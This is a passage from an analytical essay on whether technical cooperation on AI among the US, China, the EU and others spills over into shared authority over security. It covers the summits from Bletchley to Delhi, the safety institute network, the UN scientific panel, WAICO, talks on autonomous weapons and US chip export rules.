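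Max builds on political scientist Tom Casier's 2020 study of EU-Russia relations. Casier argues that a subject becomes high politics only when leaders treat it as vital. He also draws on construal-level theory, the psychological theory that people think concretely about what is close to them and abstractly about what is distant. For example, an engineer who spends a week fixing a faulty test with a Chinese colleague gets to know a person with a particular problem, while a minister who has only read briefings about Chinese military laboratories is more likely to imagine an adversary with a fixed character.

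This leads Max to a third prediction, that good relations among engineers will rarely change how leaders see a rival. Hostility can spread from leaders to engineers, but only through deliberate decisions such as sanctions. He therefore expects "fragmented coexistence", in which technical cooperation and military competition continue with little effect on each other.

Max's example of energy cooperation between the EU and Russia is out of date. He writes that it persists despite their quarrel, which was true when Casier wrote. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia cut deliveries and the EU turned to other suppliers. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from about 45% in 2021 to about 19% in 2024. The theory allows for this because governments made these decisions, but cooperation that leaders can largely end within three years is less stable than he suggests.

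The division of AI into two kinds is also doubtful. Max expects state systems to have closed, predictable designs, unlike open-ended commercial models. Yet the American military used Claude, a commercial model made by Anthropic, until a dispute with the company over the terms. The same chips can train a model for hospitals or for an army. When a test shows that a model can plan a cyberattack, its developer learns of a danger, and an intelligence agency learns what the model could do for it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes in its 2025 yearbook that some civilian models could help people learn to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

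Max partly anticipates this objection by treating the boundary as something governments fight over. The United States moved advanced chips into the strategic category in October 2022 by restricting sales to China. European officials resisted American efforts to treat Chinese AI equipment the same way. China gains from keeping the boundary vague, since a company with military ties can still buy parts and hire researchers as an ordinary business.

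Governments can divide their agreements more easily than they can divide the technology. They can exclude weapons from a common body's mandate, even if that body studies models that armies also use. Turobov and colleagues rely on this kind of division when they assign different fields to different forums. But any government can end the arrangement by declaring that a field has become a security matter.

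### Seven strands of cooperation

The table applies Schmitter's test of tasks and authority, and adds a column for security.

| Strand | Common tasks | Common authority | Security | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Grew from extreme risks to jobs, energy and access | None | Prominent at first, then marginal | Spill-around |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024–26 | Stayed with testing methods | None | Grew in national institutes, not in the network | Encapsulation |
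| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025–26 | Broad from the start | None | Military uses excluded | Encapsulation |
| United States–China talks, 2023–24 | General safety, then one promise about nuclear weapons | None | Present early on | Encapsulation |
| Summits on military AI, 2023–26 | Changed little | None, and both great powers withdrew their support | The whole subject | Spillback, in the loose sense |
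| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Broad, in a new body | Very little | Absent from its announced tasks | Spill-around |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013–26 | Moved from discussion to drafting | Each government keeps a veto | The whole subject | Encapsulation so far |

None of the seven is a case of spillover, though some came closer than others.

### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

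In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. As *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records, the declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI. Governments also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which has continued since.

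The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to functional spillover. Once governments had agreed that some risks were severe, they needed to decide how much risk was too much. Twenty-seven governments and the EU agreed to work on common risk thresholds before the following summit, but China did not join them. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

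The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no common thresholds. The French hosts had widened the subject to include jobs, energy and AI for public services. About sixty countries signed the final statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text had too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. In Delhi a year later, more than eighty governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration about spreading AI's benefits. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

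The number of signatories roughly tripled while the commitments in the declarations became less demanding. This fits Hoffmann's argument fairly well, because the work stalled when it reached thresholds that might have imposed constraints. However, Donald Trump returned to office between the Seoul and Paris summits, and a different American president might have continued the work. The record is not enough to separate the two explanations. Some of the work on thresholds survived outside the summits, in companies' published safety policies.

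### The institutes that changed their names

The network of AI safety institutes was the most favourable case for neofunctionalism. It held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Most were rich democracies, and nearly all were on friendly terms. The institutes' staff jointly tested models in several languages, and later AI agents. These exercises created the regular contact that Lindberg had expected to change officials' habits.

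Security soon became more important, but within the national institutes rather than in their joint work. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. That June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing rivals' AI systems and resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2025 the center published tests in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did worse than American ones and were easier to hijack. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

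The British and American governments gave their own testing institutes more security work but gave the network no new powers. Hoffmann's argument implied that governments might instead restrict an institute as its work approached security. There was functional pressure to extend the work into security, since anyone who tests powerful models will find things that matter to national security, but this pressure strengthened national bodies rather than the network.

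China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is outside the network. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe its rise as pivotal for the country's governance of advanced AI, but expect it to face substantial difficulties at home and growing tension abroad. Including China would help the network understand the risks of all leading models, but that need has not been enough to bring China in.

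### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Its resolution of 26 August 2025, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, sets the terms for both and confines them to non-military uses of AI. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

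The United States opposed even the UN's scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 it voted against the list of experts, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The panel produced its first findings that July. The summary, the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), promises a balanced assessment, defined as one without undue optimism or pessimism.

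Li Yan, who directs a technology and security institute at a large Beijing think tank, credits the UN with moving from ethical appeals towards scientific assessment and risk monitoring. Li recommends using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms", which is close to the idea of spillover, in a volume from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). But Li observes that AI is accelerating while governance still proceeds gradually and by consensus, and sees this gap as the basic difficulty. Small cooperation would probably widen the gap unless it produced large mechanisms much faster than it has so far.

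The ban on military subjects may be hard to keep. If the panel assesses whether models can help make a pathogen, it is studying a security problem even though no army is involved. Haas would expect the experts to ask for a wider mandate eventually. Until governments grant one, the panel is a clear case of encapsulation.

### Talks that began with security

The US-China talks look at first like a small success for spillover. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to address the risks of advanced AI. Lau noted in *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* that they gave no specifics on military use. The Geneva meeting and the promise about nuclear weapons followed in 2024.

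The promise of human control owed little to technical work, although the order of events suggests a link. Human control had been American policy since at least 2022, and the promise did not require either government to change its forces or let the other check them. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests building on the promise with an official dialogue about military AI. In April 2025, such a dialogue was still only one of several proposed options.

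A separate series of summits on military AI lost the support of both the United States and China. Both countries endorsed a general call for responsible use at The Hague in February 2023, but only the United States endorsed the follow-up in Seoul in September 2024. Neither endorsed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. About 35 of the 85 governments present signed. Each text was more specific than the last, which may explain some of the lost support. China was still willing to talk, and its delegate presented his government's idea of "human-centered" military AI at the A Coruña summit.

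The one recent advance on security came from the much older UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that, without a specific treaty, states have had to consider whether existing laws of war are enough. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to prepare a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

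These talks have taken place in an arms control forum from the start. No AI summit or testing network led to them, so they do not support Haas's argument. They count against the crudest form of the opposing view, that governments will not discuss common rules for weapons at all. They fit Hoffmann's more careful argument because the forum works by consensus, which lets any government block a rule it dislikes.

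### China's new organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of that month (央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026)).

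The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members by November. China's legislature approved the founding agreement on 6 November (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first member to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

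The official accounts describe very modest powers. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list three priorities:

- Training, joint research and better access to AI for developing countries.
- A platform that matches countries that need technology with those that can supply it, along with support for open-source AI.
- Support for the UN's role in governing AI.

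According to accounts of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, membership will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also mentions harmonising technical standards. None of these accounts mentions inspections, limits on training or military AI.

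Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, pointed out that the founding text of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was not public when the organisation began, so little was known about its budget, structure or conditions of admission. He also noted that the absentees included the United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea and India. CLAWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, calls WAICO's immediate powers modest but sees a serious Chinese attempt to write technology rules. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* finds China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

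WAICO is an example of spill-around because governments added tasks by creating another body that leaves each of them in control. Unlike most AI bodies, it has a member, China, that can pay for the others and appears willing to do so. Mattli thought integration needed such a leader. But a leader can use the role to spread its own standards without accepting any limits itself, and none of WAICO's announced tasks would let the other members restrain a Chinese laboratory.

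The United States has been building its own groups of countries. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership, began with seven countries in December 2025 and now has 25 signatories, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Another 35 countries signed an American statement on AI's opportunities in June 2026. The State Department has drafted a letter warning those 35 against "duplicative initiatives", but it had not sent the letter when the article appeared, and the draft does not name China or WAICO. Some countries belong to both camps. If Washington makes them choose, technical cooperation will become another part of the rivalry that its supporters hoped it would soften.

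### Where authority did grow

American export rules have expanded in a way neofunctionalists would recognise, with gaps in one rule leading to the next. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers, so a year later the United States lowered the performance limit. Chinese developers could also rent computing power in other countries, where the same chips were legal. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026).

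Each restriction achieved less than Washington wanted until the government added another. This matches Lindberg's definition of functional spillover, except that the powers went to the American government rather than a common institution. Commercial interests still had some influence. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip well above the earlier limits, in return for a share of the revenue.

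The November rule could do considerable damage to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres. Damage of this kind would give the Chinese government less reason to show American inspectors how many chips its companies have. But the rule might later help inspectors under an international agreement, because data centre operators have to know who uses their computing power to apply it, and inspectors would want the same information.

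The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also purely national. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

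Advocates of technical cooperation hoped an international network would develop outside checks of this kind, among other things. The companies accepted them from their own government within about two months, though only as a voluntary promise. An international agreement could still follow, since governments could recognise one another's auditors. But American companies now have one less reason to ask for a common authority, because they can show customers an audit without one.

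### Whether three years is too short

Defenders of Haas can reply that it is too early to expect results. The coal and steel treaty preceded the euro by 48 years. In the summer of 1955, three years after the High Authority began work, it still ran only coal and steel, and the plan for a European army had collapsed. An observer might well have called this encapsulation, yet the six member states signed the Treaty of Rome less than two years later.

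The summits, the network, the UN panel, the American–Chinese talks and WAICO have existed for a combined total of about ten years, and none has gained real authority over a security matter. Suppose a believer in spillover gives each a 10% chance a year of doing so, and a sceptic gives each 1%. The chance of seeing no case by now is then 35% on the believer's view (0.9 to the power of ten) and 90% on the sceptic's. By this rough calculation, the record is about 2.6 times as likely if the sceptic is right.

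Even that overstates the evidence, because these efforts are not independent of one another. Almost all of them are affected by relations between Washington and Beijing. If they succeed or fail together, the record amounts to a single three-year trial, and the figures become 73% and 97%, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. The absence of spillover since 2023 is therefore only weak evidence against the theory.

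The comparison with 1955 gives Haas less support in another respect. The High Authority could bind governments and companies from its first day, and the open question was whether its powers would spread. None of the AI bodies has such a power. The AI bodies have also not been especially slow to set up. The High Authority began work 27 months after Schuman's announcement, while the UN panel delivered its preliminary report about 22 months after the General Assembly decided to create it.

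The technology has moved much faster than either. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. At its release in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. One benchmark may exaggerate general progress, because developers work hard on a famous test, but even 70.3% is a very large increase in eight months.

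In the eight months that ARC-AGI-3 took to go from almost unsolved to solved, the UN panel wrote its preliminary report, 38 countries signed an agreement to set up WAICO, and governments decided to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The drafting alone may take two years, three times as long. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, praises China for ratifying the WAICO agreement in under four months because governance cannot wait. That is quick for a treaty, but it is about half the time it took to solve the benchmark.

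The theory may therefore survive if spillover needs decades, but it would be much less useful for AI. A defender could answer that fast technology also produces crises faster, and in Schmitter's model crises make governments reconsider their institutions. This is possible, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos did change minds in the White House, but the measures that followed were American.

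### What would settle the argument

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be strong evidence against Hoffmann's view, especially if it let a majority or an outside inspector overrule a great power. It would lend little support to Haas's view, because the weapons talks were about security from the start. Better evidence for Haas would be a technical body that gained authority over security because its earlier work had shown the need for it. For example, members of the testing network might find that they could not trust one another's results, and governments might then give a common team the right to examine unreleased models and delay their release. The evidence would be stronger still if that team could enter both American and Chinese laboratories.

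Hoffmann's view would be strengthened if governments reduced the role of a shared body once its findings began to matter. They might, for instance, stop sharing test results once those results affected export licences, or refuse to renew the UN panel after it reported on models that help make weapons. Another decade of useful joint testing without any shared power to stop anything would also support his view.

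Max's prediction of coexistence would be wrong if cooperation in one sphere started to change the other. For example, it would be wrong if shared safety tests led the United States and China to open their military programmes, or if a chip dispute spread, without any decision by leaders, until American and Chinese researchers stopped working together.

An agreement reached after a disaster would be the hardest case to interpret. If the United States and China accepted common limits within weeks of a serious AI accident, shared fear would probably explain the decision better than years of technical meetings. Haas's supporters could argue that the meetings contributed if the negotiators relied on existing tests, definitions and personal contacts. But to show that this technical work caused the agreement rather than just sped up its drafting, they would need evidence that at least one government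 had refused such limits before the work and changed its mind because of it.
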